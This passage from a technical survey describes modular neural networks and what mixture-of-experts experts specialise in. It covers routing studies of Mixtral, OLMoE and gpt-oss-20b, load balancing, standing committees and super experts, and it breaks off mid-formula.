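All of these designs skip or repeat parts whose order is fixed. Neural module networks, which Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2016 to answer questions about images, determine the order from the question. They have a stock of small modules with names such as "attend" and "combine". Most modules output an attention map, a grid of numbers that shows which areas of the image matter.

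For the question "Is there a red shape above a circle?", a grammar parser produces the layout

measure[is]( combine[and]( attend[red], re-attend[above]( attend[circle] ) ) )

and the network then runs it from the inside out:

1. attend[circle] produces a map with high values where there are circles.
2. re-attend[above] shifts the high values upwards, to the regions above the circles.
3. attend[red] produces a map of the red regions.
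4. combine[and] keeps the places that are high on both maps.
5. measure[is] turns the remaining map into "yes" or "no".

The question "Is there a circle above a red shape?" needs the same five modules, with attend[red] and attend[circle] swapped. The network for a question about colour would end in a different module, classify[colour], which takes the image as well as the map as input.

The training data contains only images, questions and answers, with no labels marking where the circles are for attend[circle]. Training adjusts all the modules in a layout together, and each module is supposed to learn its function because it has to be useful in every layout that contains it. But when Subramanian and colleagues checked the intermediate outputs of later neural module networks in 2020, they found that modules often did not do what their names suggested, even though the networks answered well.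 Extra training on the intermediate steps made the modules' behaviour match their names much better, with little loss of accuracy.

### Learning which modules to use

Kirsch, Kunze and Barber (2018), in *Modular Networks*, dropped both the module names and the parser. Their modules start out interchangeable, and a learned controller selects K of M modules at each layer. This resembles a mixture of experts, except that several layers can share one pool of modules, so the same module can be used at different depths.

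The controller, like a router, can end up using only a few modules, which Kirsch and colleagues call module collapse. They avoid it by alternating between two steps, without a penalty for uneven use.

In the first step, the controller proposes a few combinations of modules for a training example. The algorithm compares them with the combination it last used for that example and keeps the one that best balances how well it predicts the correct answer with how probable the controller rates it. In the second step, the combinations stay fixed while training improves the modules on their examples and teaches the controller to predict the assignments. Every example starts with a random combination, so all modules get something to learn from. The second step must include many updates before the next reassignment, or the modules still collapse. Collapsed networks also fit the data worse, so using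 a variety of modules did not reduce quality.

On a small collection of news text, choosing one of 15 modules for each word gave a perplexity of 230 (lower is better). A network with one fixed module reached 247, and one with three fixed modules, which does three times the computation, reached 241. Choosing three of 15 gave 246, no better than the three fixed modules. These models were tiny, with 32 numbers per word. On images, the modular network fitted its training data better than an ordinary network but did no better on new images, because the controller had learned to react to accidental details.

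In 2019, Goyal, Lamb and colleagues proposed Recurrent Independent Mechanisms, a network of several small recurrent networks, each with its own parameters and state. These modules compete to be updated, with no central controller choosing among them. At every time step, each module divides its attention between the current input and a dummy input of zeros. A fixed number of modules, those that give the dummy the least attention, update their states and can read from the states of all the others. The rest keep their states unchanged.

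A module can therefore keep information while the input is irrelevant to it. In one test, the network had to repeat a string of digits after a long blank stretch. It still succeeded when the stretch was much longer than in training, but an ordinary recurrent network failed.

### LeCun's configurator

Yann LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, applies the idea to a whole agent. The proposed agent has a perception module, a world model that predicts what will happen, a cost module that rates how bad the predicted outcomes are, and an actor that searches for low-cost actions. Another module, the configurator, would set up the others for each task by adjusting their parameters and attention, for example by feeding extra tokens into a transformer. The same world model could then simulate different situations, such as a chess position or a kitchen.

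LeCun argues for a single configurable world model mainly because tasks share knowledge. Facts about how objects move and fall are useful for both cooking and carpentry, and an agent with a separate world model for each task would have to relearn them each time. One worry is that the configurator takes over the hardest part of the problem, which is recognising what a new task requires and breaking it down into subgoals. LeCun left open how it would learn to do this.

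The paper reports no experiments, whereas neural module networks, Modular Networks and Recurrent Independent Mechanisms were all working systems, though small ones. Researchers have since built some parts of the paper's design other than the configurator. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) includes a world model that predicts the effects of a robot arm's movements, and a search procedure that uses it to find movements leading towards a goal. A person supplies the goal as a picture, and no configurator adapts the modules.

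### Parts, interfaces and combinations

In the modular designs built so far, the parts and their interfaces stay the same across inputs, while the way the parts are combined changes. An interface is the format in which one part passes its results to the next. In a neural module network, it is mostly the attention map. For example, re-attend[above] can follow attend[circle] or attend[red] because both produce the same kind of grid. In a mixture of depths, the interface is the hidden state, which the next block must be able to use whether or not the token went through the previous block.

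Such interfaces have to be trained. When Kaplan used a 24-layer model's own output layer to read its hidden state at layer 12, at most 1.4% of the resulting tokens were acceptable. Using a trained matrix to convert the hidden state to the output layer's format raised this to between 61% and 78%. Wu and colleagues found a similar problem in models that had learned to predict from a weighted mixture of all eight passes. Reading only the last pass made their predictions worse by about 0.2 bits per byte, which is most of the difference between the smallest and largest models in the study.

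The format can also differ between kinds of text. A translation matrix that Kaplan fitted to prose worked for 66% of tokens in prose but only 17% in code. One matrix fitted to prose, code and extracted facts together did about as well on each as a matrix fitted to that type alone. He concluded that the hidden states differ by type of text, but that a single matrix can translate all of them.

A stable interface lets a researcher locate attend[circle] again in a new question and check whether it still finds circles. LeCun's configurator would make this harder, because it would change the modules themselves as well as their combination. The world model would keep its place in the agent and its connections to the other modules, but it might compute something different for each task.

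## What do experts specialise in?

Designers named the modules attend[circle] and measure[is], but the experts in a mixture-of-experts layer only have numbers. These experts become different from each other during training, so researchers have to find out afterwards what each one does, and their findings disagree. Experts seem to respond to grammar and formatting in one study and to subject areas and vocabulary in another. In other studies, they seem to handle narrow tasks, such as closing a bracket, or bundles of unrelated things. Some of the disagreement reflects real differences between models, but much of it arises because the studies measure different things.

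### Topics in Mixtral

Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, tested whether Mixtral's experts specialise in fields such as mathematics, biology and philosophy. Mixtral has eight experts in each of its 32 layers and runs two of them per token. They gave it texts from the Pile, a large collection divided by source, and counted the tokens each expert received at the first layer, a middle layer and the last. An expert that specialises in biology should receive a much larger share of the tokens in biology abstracts than in philosophy papers.

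"Mixtral of Experts" reports finding no expert that specialised in a subject. The share of tokens sent to each expert was very similar for arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers at all three layers examined. Only a set of computer-generated mathematics problems differed slightly, mostly at the first and last layers.

Individual tokens showed more regularity. The words "self" in Python code and "Question" in English text each often went through the same expert, and the spaces that indent code always went to the same experts. Neighbouring tokens also tended to share an expert. Random routing would give two neighbours the same first-choice expert 12.5% of the time. The actual rate was about 14% at the first layer, but 24% to 28% at the middle layer. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the router follows syntax more than topic. The repetition among neighbours doesn't show this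 on its own, because neighbouring tokens share a topic as well as a phrase.

Comparing shares can also miss specialisation. An expert that received chemical names in the biology abstracts and Latin terms in the philosophy papers could have the same share in both.

Lasy and colleagues repeated the analysis on a newer model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which runs four of 32 experts per token. They used about 10 million tokens from 16 subsets of the Pile and calculated, for each expert and subset,

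routing preference = subset's share of the expert's tokens / subset's share of all tokens.

If legal text makes up 5% of the collection and 10% of an expert's tokens, the expert's preference for legal text is 2. A few experts had clearly higher values for code or arXiv papers, but most values were close to 1, which means no preference.

### Domains and words in OLMoE

Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, got a different result from their own model. OLMoE has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers and runs eight per token. They defined specialisation as

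domain specialisation = tokens from the domain that the expert processes / all tokens from the domain.

Random routing would send each expert 8/64, or 12.5%, of the tokens. One expert in the first layer processed nearly 100% of the tokens from arXiv papers, and many others were far above or below 12.5% on particular kinds of text. On general web text, the load was much more even. The same formula applied to Mixtral gave values close to the 25% expected from random routing, for every domain and layer. Differences in method therefore do not fully explain this part of the disagreement.

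They then replaced the domain in the formula with a single item of vocabulary, and counted only the expert with the highest score for each token. Some experts in one middle layer received nearly every occurrence of certain words:

| Expert | Share of a word's occurrences that went to this expert first |
|---|---|
| 3 | brother 91%, daughter 78%, husband 70%, dad 62% |
| 7 | Jesus 98%, pray 81%, Quran 80%, Christ 65% |
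| 37 | Sunday 100%, Christmas 100%, Olympic 100%, rugby 100% |
| 43 | Iraq 95%, Lebanon 90%, Singapore 88%, Egypt 86% |
| 0 | pills 93%, login 82%, Essay 81%, password 81% |

Experts 3, 7 and 43 look coherent. Expert 37 combines days with sport, and expert 0 is hard to name, though its subject may be web spam.

The effects of words and domains are difficult to separate here. Expert 3 was one of the three most active experts on books, which mention family members far more often than scientific papers do, so it could be responding to fiction or just to words for family members. In later layers, the choice of expert depended more on the word the model was about to produce than on the one it had just read.

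Lasy and colleagues measured how well the current token alone predicts the choice of experts. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted selections that are correct with the share of actual selections that are predicted. A table of each token's usual experts scored 0.56 on a layer of OLMoE but only 0.30 on a layer of gpt-oss-20b. Predictors that used the hidden state, which also reflects the context, scored 0.74 and 0.73 respectively. The token alone therefore explains much of the routing in OLMoE, but much less in gpt-oss-20b.

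Neither of OLMoE's formulas shows what share of an expert's tokens comes from a given domain or word, because they divide by the number of tokens in the domain, or by the occurrences of the word, rather than by the number of tokens the expert processes. ArXiv papers make up about 0.5% of OLMoE's training data, while an expert with an average load processes 12.5% of all tokens. On data with the same mix, even an expert that receives every arXiv token would find only about 4% of its tokens there, and the other 96% could come from any other domain. An expert that is active on almost all text would also score close to 100% on arXiv papers. Wang and colleagues report a group of experts that stays active across domains in *The Illusion of Specialization*.

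### Copies and fresh starts

Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Mixtral's experts specialise less than OLMoE's because they began as copies of one dense network, Mistral 7B. The eight copies start out identical and may stay close to that starting point during training. This is a hypothesis, because the two models also differ in data, size and number of experts.

*Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) instead takes its experts from separate models for code, mathematics and Wikipedia, plus the general-purpose Llama 2, so the domains were in place before the router existed. Routing partly followed those domains. Programming tasks relied mostly on the code expert, and a set of mathematics problems relied mostly on the mathematics expert. But GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, went mainly to the code and Llama 2 experts. Without load balancing, the router stopped using the code expert altogether, even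 on programming tasks.

The number of experts probably also matters. Each of Mixtral's eight experts processes a quarter of all tokens on average, which leaves little room for a narrow speciality. But this can't be the whole explanation, because OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b both run an eighth of their experts per token, and gpt-oss-20b shows little preference for particular subsets of the Pile.

### Balancing over one text or many

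The pressure to spread tokens evenly over the experts can prevent specialisation, depending on which set of tokens must be spread evenly. Large models train on many chips, and each group of chips processes a small part of the batch, called a micro-batch. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Demons in the Detail* that common training software calculates the auxiliary loss separately for each micro-batch. A micro-batch often contains only a few texts, possibly all from the same source.

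Suppose one micro-batch contains only code and another, equally large, contains only legal text. A layer has four experts and sends each token to one of them. The router divides the code equally between experts 1 and 2 and the legal text equally between experts 3 and 4. Leaving out the strength α, the auxiliary loss is N · Σ fᵢ Pᵢ. Within each micro-batch, two experts have f = P = 1/2 and the other two have f = P = 0, so the loss is 4 × (1/4 + 1/4) = 2. Over both micro-batches, every expert has f = P = 1/4, so the loss is 1, its value at perfect balance. A router that spreads code and legal text evenly over all four experts has a loss of 1 either way. The auxiliary loss therefore penalises the specialised router only when it is computed within each micro-batch.

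Qiu and colleagues trained models of 3.4 to 43 billion parameters with both methods. When they balanced within micro-batches, no expert was active on more than 15% of the tokens in code or mathematics, and the shares hardly differed between domains. When they balanced over the whole batch, many experts were active on more than 20% of the mathematics tokens. Several kinds of Chinese text had many of their most-used experts in common, and few of these were among the most-used experts for code.

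The models also became better at predicting text. In the smallest one, perplexity fell from 7.38 to 7.20 when the balancing covered 512 sequences instead of two. A larger sample also gives a more accurate estimate of each expert's load, which could have caused the improvement. To check this, the researchers calculated the load from a random sample of the whole batch that was no larger than a micro-batch. Perplexity was 7.21, almost as good as with the full batch, so the improvement came from the variety of the tokens and not their number.

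The change has to come early. Switching to the larger scope a tenth of the way through training gave 7.28, and switching halfway gave 7.32. In OLMoE, up to 60% of expert choices already matched the final ones after 1% of training, so the router may have little time to reorganise.

Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues studied the same effect in *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026), using text whose domains are easy to tell apart. They trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, such as Thai, Hebrew and Korean. Their measure, routing purity, is the share of an expert's tokens that come from its most common language, averaged over the experts. An expert with 90% Thai tokens contributes 0.9. Unlike OLMoE's formulas, this measure divides by the number of tokens routed to the expert.

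When the balancing covered one text at a time, purity rose only if the researchers weakened the balancing, which left some experts underused. Balancing across more texts at once allowed both high purity and even use. A tight limit on the number of tokens per expert undid this benefit, because tokens in the same language then competed for the same few places. The balancing method made little difference. Wang, Gao and colleagues found biases slightly better than auxiliary losses, but Falke and colleagues, like Qiu and colleagues, found the two about equal when both covered the same tokens.

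Falke and colleagues also tested whether specialisation by language is useful. They reserved four experts for each language and forced some or all tokens to use their own language's experts. Forcing every token made predictions worse than letting the router choose. Forcing only the half of the tokens whose language was easiest to recognise gave the best result, better than all the routers trained without forcing. Digits, punctuation and names occur in every language, so they gain little from experts reserved for one.

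The effect on prediction also appeared in a model with 9.6 billion parameters and ordinary training data, where a larger scope helped most on scientific and mathematical text. That experiment did not measure purity. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they looked mainly at how often experts were selected. Neither study shows what the experts do to the tokens they receive.

### Selected, but how much does it contribute?

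The router can select an expert that then adds almost nothing. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, therefore measure an expert's contribution as

contribution = routing weight × length of the expert's output,

where the output is a list of numbers and its length is the square root of the sum of their squares. An expert with a weight of 0.6 and an output of length 1 contributes 0.6. Another with a weight of only 0.2 and an output of length 10 contributes 2, so it moves the hidden state more than three times as far.

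For every expert in 14 layers of three models, including OLMoE, one study collected the 20 passages in which the expert's contribution was largest. A language model read these passages, along with the words that the expert made more likely, and wrote a one-sentence label for the expert. A second language model then had to use the label to distinguish ten new passages in which the expert was active from ten in which other experts were active. Most labels reached an F1 score above 0.8.

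The labels describe narrow tasks more often than subjects. One expert in a late layer of OLMoE is active inside LaTeX formatting commands and makes closing brackets more likely. Another, in an early layer, helps complete the names of chemicals, for instance after the "amine" in "glutamine". A third completes abbreviations from role-playing games, and an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the names of Iranian provinces and districts. A few look more like subject experts, such as one for patents and legal documents. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in fine-grained tasks that may occur in only one domain but don't cover all of it.

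They tested 30 of the OLMoE labels on new sentences. For one expert, the sentence was "We need to address the elephant in the room". If its label was right, the expert should be active at the last "the" and make "room" more likely. In most tests, the expert was the largest contributor to the expected word or among the eight largest. Being among the eight largest is a weak test, since only eight experts run for each token. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, but random routing would leave it out 87.5% of the time. More usefully, the router consistently selected the expert on sentences that matched its label. They calculated how much the expert's output favoured the expected word but did not switch the expert off, so the test can't show whether the model depended on it.

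### Cleaner neurons, mixed experts

Herbst and colleagues had another reason to expect coherent experts. Many neurons in dense networks are polysemantic, meaning they are active for several unrelated concepts. The researchers compared 12 models, some dense and some mixture-of-experts, on 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX, code and natural-language text. For each concept, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise it from the activations of one to 64 neurons. In mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron was often nearly enough, while probes on dense models usually needed more. Probes did better on OLMoE than on a dense model from the same family with about seven times as many active parameters. They did worse on Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts per token, than on models that run a smaller fraction.

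The comparison favours mixtures of experts in two ways. Each probe only saw tokens that the router had sent to its expert, so the router had already done some of the sorting. The researchers also reported the best result from any expert in any layer. The best of many candidates tends to score higher, and OLMoE has 1,024 experts, whereas a dense model has one MLP per layer.

An expert can lack a single specialty even if each of its neurons responds to only one kind of input. Each expert in OLMoE has 1,024 neurons, according to *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026). Some could respond only to brackets and others only to recipes.

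Another of Herbst and colleagues' results is equally consistent with such a mixed expert. They sorted the vocabulary into groups of related words, at levels ranging from 10 broad groups to 5,000 narrow ones, and compared the words each expert promoted with the average for its layer. In late layers, experts differed from the average far more on the narrow groups than on the broad ones, which the researchers took as evidence that experts specialise in narrow tasks. But an expert that promoted closing brackets, names of spices and days of the week would produce the same pattern, because its words would be concentrated in a few narrow groups spread across several broad ones.

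### Bundles of unrelated features

Lasy and colleagues argue that experts are typically mixed in this way, and call this superposed specialisation. Their method, RouterInterp, starts from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates a hidden state into a short list of active features chosen from tens of thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as a topic or a grammatical pattern.

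They looked for the features that best predict when the router selects an expert:

1. For each token, they calculated how far the expert's score was above or below the score it needed for selection.
2. They estimated how much each active feature raised that margin.
3. They gave each feature to at most one expert and kept the top 20 for each.
4. A language model described every feature, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning.

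An expert with a single coherent domain should have all 20 features in one cluster. If features fell at random into 50 equal clusters, 20 features would occupy an average of 50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰), or about 16.6 clusters. The actual averages were 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b. An expert's features are thus more closely related than a random selection, but far from limited to a single topic. One expert's description combined instructions for the C compiler with herbs and spices, and another combined medical conditions with electronic components.

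The researchers suggest two reasons why one expert handles many topics. Topics that rarely appear together can share an expert with little interference, because the expert seldom has to process both at once. Load balancing may also be responsible. If the balancing penalty covers only a few texts, it forces tokens from the same topic into different experts, and each expert ends up with pieces of many topics. If that is right, models balanced over whole batches should have more coherent experts. Counting the clusters in Qiu and colleagues' two kinds of model would test this.

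An expert could have a main subject even though the average is 11 clusters. If ten of its features belonged to one topic and the other ten were scattered over ten more, the count would also be 11. The count also gives a topic that covers most of the expert's tokens the same weight as one that rarely occurs. Assigning each feature to only one expert could raise the number too. Several experts process every token, so the same feature can matter to many of them, and some of an expert's most important features may be assigned to others.

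### Can an expert have one task and many topics?

Herbst and colleagues' labels describe an expert's strongest contributions, whereas RouterInterp describes when the router selects the expert. The two descriptions can differ and both be right. If an OLMoE expert processes 12.5% of a million tokens, it processes 125,000 tokens, but Herbst and colleagues' label comes from 20 passages. The expert could contribute most strongly to closing LaTeX brackets even if most of its tokens have nothing to do with LaTeX.

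Lasy and colleagues tested how well labels of this kind predict when an expert is selected. They generated new labels with Herbst and colleagues' method and gave them to a language model, which used them to decide whether the expert was active in each of 100 passages. Each expert had been active in 15 of the 100 passages. The table shows the average F1 scores for the labels and for a list of the 100 tokens that most often accompany each expert's activation.

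| Description | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| List of frequent tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Label from the strongest contributions | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| RouterInterp | 0.492 | 0.602 |

In OLMoE, 19% of the strongest-contribution labels scored zero because they were too narrow. Herbst and colleagues reported scores above 0.8, but their test was easier, so the results don't conflict. Half of their passages were positive, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 0.67. With 15 positive passages in 100, the same strategy would score only 0.26. Their positive passages also came from the expert's strongest contributions, which the label was meant to describe.

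The choice of passages explains only part of the difference. On gpt-oss-20b, labels based on the passages with the highest routing scores reached 0.417, not much better than those based on the strongest contributions. The larger gain came from sorting the passages by feature before describing them, so that a frequent topic could not crowd out the rest. Even then, the labels scored about 0.5, which leaves much of the routing unexplained.

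The evidence therefore favours the view that the router selects the same expert for several kinds of input. This limits what researchers can infer from an expert's label. If the router selects the bracket expert on a new input, they can't conclude that a bracket is about to close.

It is still unclear whether the other topics matter to the model's output. The bracket expert's label covers nearly everything it does if it adds almost nothing outside LaTeX, but leaves out most of its work if it adds a great deal there. Switching the expert off only on tokens outside LaTeX, and measuring how much worse the predictions become, would help to settle this. The ablations that Lasy and colleagues cite show that certain experts matter for a task, but the same experts may also matter for many others. In one study, a model kept most of its ability to write code after researchers removed half of its experts.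 In another, switching off a small set of experts reliably changed whether a model refused unsafe requests.

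## What stays fixed in routing, and what changes with context?

If the router selects the same expert for unrelated kinds of input, a few experts in each layer might process almost everything. A mixture-of-experts model would then work largely like a dense network, and only the remaining routing choices would depend on the input. How fixed routing looks depends heavily on where researchers measure it. Routing looks much steadier when averaged over a whole subject than for single tokens, and it can look steadier at the end of a question than in the answer that follows.

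### The standing committee

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues looked for experts that stay active across subjects. They gave OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects, and grouped the subjects into nine domains, such as mathematics, the humanities, and business and law. For each domain and layer, they averaged each expert's routing weight over the questions and listed the k experts with the highest averages, where k is the number of experts the model selects per token.

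These lists hardly differed between domains, with a mean Jaccard overlap of about 0.87 in all three models. Two lists of eight that differ in one expert have an overlap of 7/9, or 0.78, so a typical pair of domains differed by less than one expert. Two random lists of eight from OLMoE's 64 experts would share one expert on average, an overlap of about 0.07. In the least stable layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the overlap fell to 0.53.

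The researchers used these lists to pick a "standing committee" of experts for each layer. To qualify, an expert had to be on the list in more than 80% of the domains, which means at least eight of the nine. They then kept each qualifying expert unless another expert had both a better average rank and a steadier one. In the layers shown in the main results, committees have two to five members and hold up to 70.5% of the routing weight.

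The 70.5% is the maximum, and comes from four experts in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which selects six of 64 experts per token. Four experts that were active on every question with average weights would hold 4/6 of the weight, or 67%, so the figure mainly reflects how regularly the router selects these four. The committees hold more than half the weight in only 15 of the three models' 90 layers, and in none of OLMoE's 16, although the study describes them as consistently holding the majority. In 21 layers, the committee is a single expert.

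The researchers also used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally routing weight is distributed. It is 0 if all experts have equal weight and close to 1 if one expert has nearly all of it. The coefficient was 0.90 in OLMoE, 0.92 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.95 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the researchers concluded that larger pools of experts strengthen the dominance of a few. But a layer that always used the same k of its E experts equally would have a coefficient of 1 − k/E, which is 0.88, 0.91 and 0.94 for these three models. The fraction of experts each model runs therefore explains most of the difference between them.

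### Exam questions and web text

By default, Wang, Xu and colleagues read the routing at the last token of each question. If every question ends with the same words, such as "Answer:", that token is identical in all nine domains, and the model is always about to produce an answer letter. Averaging over a domain then removes much of the variation between questions. Both choices make a high overlap more likely, so the shared format may explain part of the overlap.

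The study's own follow-up supports this suspicion. The researchers repeated the analysis on DeepSeek-V2-Lite with web text in ten languages and again found small committees, which held between 12% and 66% of the weight, but most of the members were different. In the 14 layers with results for both kinds of text, the exam committees have 32 members in total, and only eight of them are also on the web committee for the same layer. Random committees of the same sizes would share about one member, so some experts do persist across both kinds of text.

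Committee membership also depends on k, the number of experts selected per token. When the researchers made OLMoE select six experts instead of eight, only 39% of the original committee members remained. With four experts, 17% remained, and with 12 or 16, fewer than 30% did.

Wang, Xu and colleagues propose that the committees handle grammar and the structure of reasoning, while other experts supply knowledge of the subject. Words such as "the", "which" and "suppose" went to the same committee members across domains, but technical terms did not. However, the researchers counted a link between a word and an expert only if it appeared in at least three domains. This rule favors common words like "the" and nearly excludes specialized terms such as the name of an enzyme.

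They also tested whether DeepSeek-V2-Lite depends on its committees by blocking the committee in one layer at a time and redistributing that committee's routing weight among the other experts.

| Blocked committee | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| Layer 2 | 12% | 52% | 36% |
| Layer 10 | 9% | 55% | 36% |
| Layer 26 | 3% | 59% | 38% |

The effect is large, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not systematically compare it with the effect of blocking random experts or other equally busy experts. The model's accuracy was also oddly low. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that had lost all its knowledge could still get about 25% right by guessing. With the committee in layer 26 blocked, only about 5% of the model's answers were right. Blocking the committee must have done something other than remove knowledge, perhaps disrupting how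 the model selects an answer letter.

### Super experts and driver experts

An expert can be indispensable without having much routing weight on average. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a handful of experts produce outputs containing a few extremely large numbers. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, three of the 6,144 experts reach peaks of 744, 540 and 430, and the next highest peak is 63.5. The researchers tested models with these "super experts" removed and, as a control, with random experts removed instead. The table shows the share of GSM8K word problems that each model solved.

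| Model | Super experts | Intact model | Without super experts | Without random experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | 89.6% | 42.4% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 | 37.8% | 9.8% | 37.4% |
| Mixtral | 1 | 57.3% | 24.3% | 58.2% |

DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, went from 79% to zero on a mathematics competition when it lost its ten super experts.

The function of super experts depends little on the subject of the text. The large numbers they produce stay in the hidden state through most of the later layers and create attention sinks, which are tokens, often the first in the text, that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. When Su and colleagues removed the super experts, the sinks collapsed and attention no longer worked properly. The same experts served this function on English web text, Chinese exam questions, mathematics and code, and they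 remained the super experts after further training that followed pre-training.

The super experts are better evidence of a fixed component than the standing committees, because they stay the same across kinds of text and their ablation has a control. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, none of the three super experts belongs to the committee for its layer. A likely reason is that super experts respond most strongly to sink tokens, whereas the committee study looked at the last token.

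In *What Gets Activated*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) changed each expert's router score slightly and measured how much the model's predicted probabilities shifted. They called the experts with the largest effects "driver experts". In Mixtral and two older models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, reducing these experts' router scores lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by five to nine percentage points, but lowered accuracy on MMLU by less than one point.

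Words that activated driver experts included "what", "how" and "because" on MMLU, and "sum" and "minimum" in mathematics. But the researchers identified the driver experts separately for each task, so their results do not show that the same few experts drive the model across tasks. The comparison also leaves out random experts, so it is hard to tell how much the driver experts differ from them.

### A linear router and nearby hidden states

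Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that these patterns come from the hidden states and not from the routing mechanism. A router multiplies the hidden state by fixed numbers and adds up the results, so two similar hidden states must get similar scores. In simple form, their bound is

difference in scores ≤ sensitivity of the router × difference in hidden states,

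where both differences are lengths and the sensitivity is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a difference.

The four-expert router from the earlier example has a sensitivity of about 1.90. The two hidden states, (1.49, 1.51) and (1.51, 1.49), are 0.028 apart, so their lists of scores can be at most 0.054 apart. They are actually 0.035 apart. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove a tighter version of this bound by measuring the sensitivity only along the main directions in which real hidden states vary and adding a small remainder for the other directions.

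The bound limits the scores but does not guarantee that the router will select the same experts. In the example, it selects experts 3 and 2 for one hidden state and experts 3 and 1 for the other. Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026) state in *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* that the selection stays the same if every score changes by less than half the gap between the lowest selected score and the highest unselected one. Here the gap is 0.02, so the limit is 0.01, but three scores change by 0.02.

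Very different hidden states can be routed to the same experts. A router with 64 experts has a weight matrix with 64 rows, and adding the same amount to every score does not change the ranking. Its selection can therefore depend on at most 63 independent directions, while a hidden state can have thousands of dimensions. Two hidden states that differ only in directions that don't affect the ranking go to the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick measured five models on web text and found that in all of them, close hidden states had close scores, but distant ones sometimes did too.

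This account can explain a standing committee of experts without further assumptions. Exam questions share a format and grammar, so their hidden states share features that the router responds to.

The experts are still not interchangeable. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (Tian, Xu and Li, 2026) identified the 128 directions that best describe the hidden states each expert receives, for every expert in six models. These directions overlapped heavily between experts, so the experts do not divide the space into separate regions. But in all 18 layers tested, the selected experts' directions described a token's hidden state better than those of other experts that were selected equally often. In the median layer, the other experts' directions left 28% more of the hidden state undescribed.

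The way routing changes from layer to layer may also be fairly constant, even though expert 12 in one layer has no special connection to expert 12 in the next. Labzin and colleagues took the part of the hidden state that affects each router's selection and rotated it into coordinates common to all layers. A single linear rule then predicted each layer's state from the previous one, explaining 79% to 90% as much of the variation as rules fitted separately to each pair of layers. In OLMoE, the predicted states recovered about 70% of the experts that the next layer selected.

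### Balancing and shared directions

A router that responded freely to what all hidden states have in common would send too many tokens to the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick write each hidden state as

h = μ + ξ,

where μ is the part that all tokens share and ξ is the part that distinguishes this one. The scores then have two parts as well, one from μ and one from ξ. In the four-expert example, a shared part of (1, 1) adds 1 to the scores of experts 1 and 2, adds 2 to expert 3's and subtracts 1 from expert 4's. Expert 3 thus starts with an advantage on every token, and expert 4 with a disadvantage.

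An auxiliary loss penalises the resulting imbalance, so training changes the router rows until μ adds about the same amount to every score. An equal addition does not change the ranking, so expert selection then depends on ξ alone. The proof assumes a simplified loss and small scores. In a real model, the loss for predicting text also shapes the router, so the effect should be only partial.

This argument could explain why balancing within micro-batches reduced specialisation in Qiu and colleagues' models. If a micro-batch contains only code, μ includes whatever marks the text as code. Balancing within the micro-batch then trains the router to ignore the information it needs to send code and legal text to different experts.

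In gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with an auxiliary load-balancing loss, hidden states become more alike in deeper layers. The router's scores do not become more alike after layer 11, because the router responds only weakly to the direction the hidden states share. Trinity-Mini, which uses no auxiliary loss, does not show this weak response. The balancing method could explain the difference, since a bias can cancel an expert's advantage directly and the router rows would not have to change. But Trinity-Mini's developers also used a different optimiser, and its hidden states do not become more alike with depth, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the balancing method.

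### The same word in different contexts

A token's hidden state depends on the text before it as well as on the token itself, so under the geometric account, context should affect routing. But in an earlier study of OpenMoE, a family of open mixture-of-experts models, Xue and colleagues (2024) found that a token goes to much the same experts whatever the surrounding text, and described this specialisation as context-independent. They found coherent routing by kinds of token, such as special characters and auxiliary verbs, but not by topic, language or task.

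Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick put the word "apple" into an everyday text and a text about programming, and recorded which experts gpt-oss-20b selected for it. The selections largely overlapped in the first layer, but the overlap shrank in later layers. The same happened with a six-token sentence in an everyday and a medical context. Wang and colleagues suspect that OpenMoE's router looked independent of context because the model was not trained for long enough. Their test covers one word and one sentence in one model, and they plot the selected experts without reporting a number for the overlap. Models may also differ in how much their routing depends on context. In tests by Lasy and colleagues, the token alone predicted much more of the routing in OLMoE than in gpt-oss-20b.

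Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, using 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, either in the same sense or in two different ones. "Carry", for instance, means different things in "you must carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". If meaning affects routing, the model should select more of the same experts when the word's sense is the same.

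Some experts overlap by chance, so the researchers corrected for this:

score = (shared experts − expected number) / (k − expected number)

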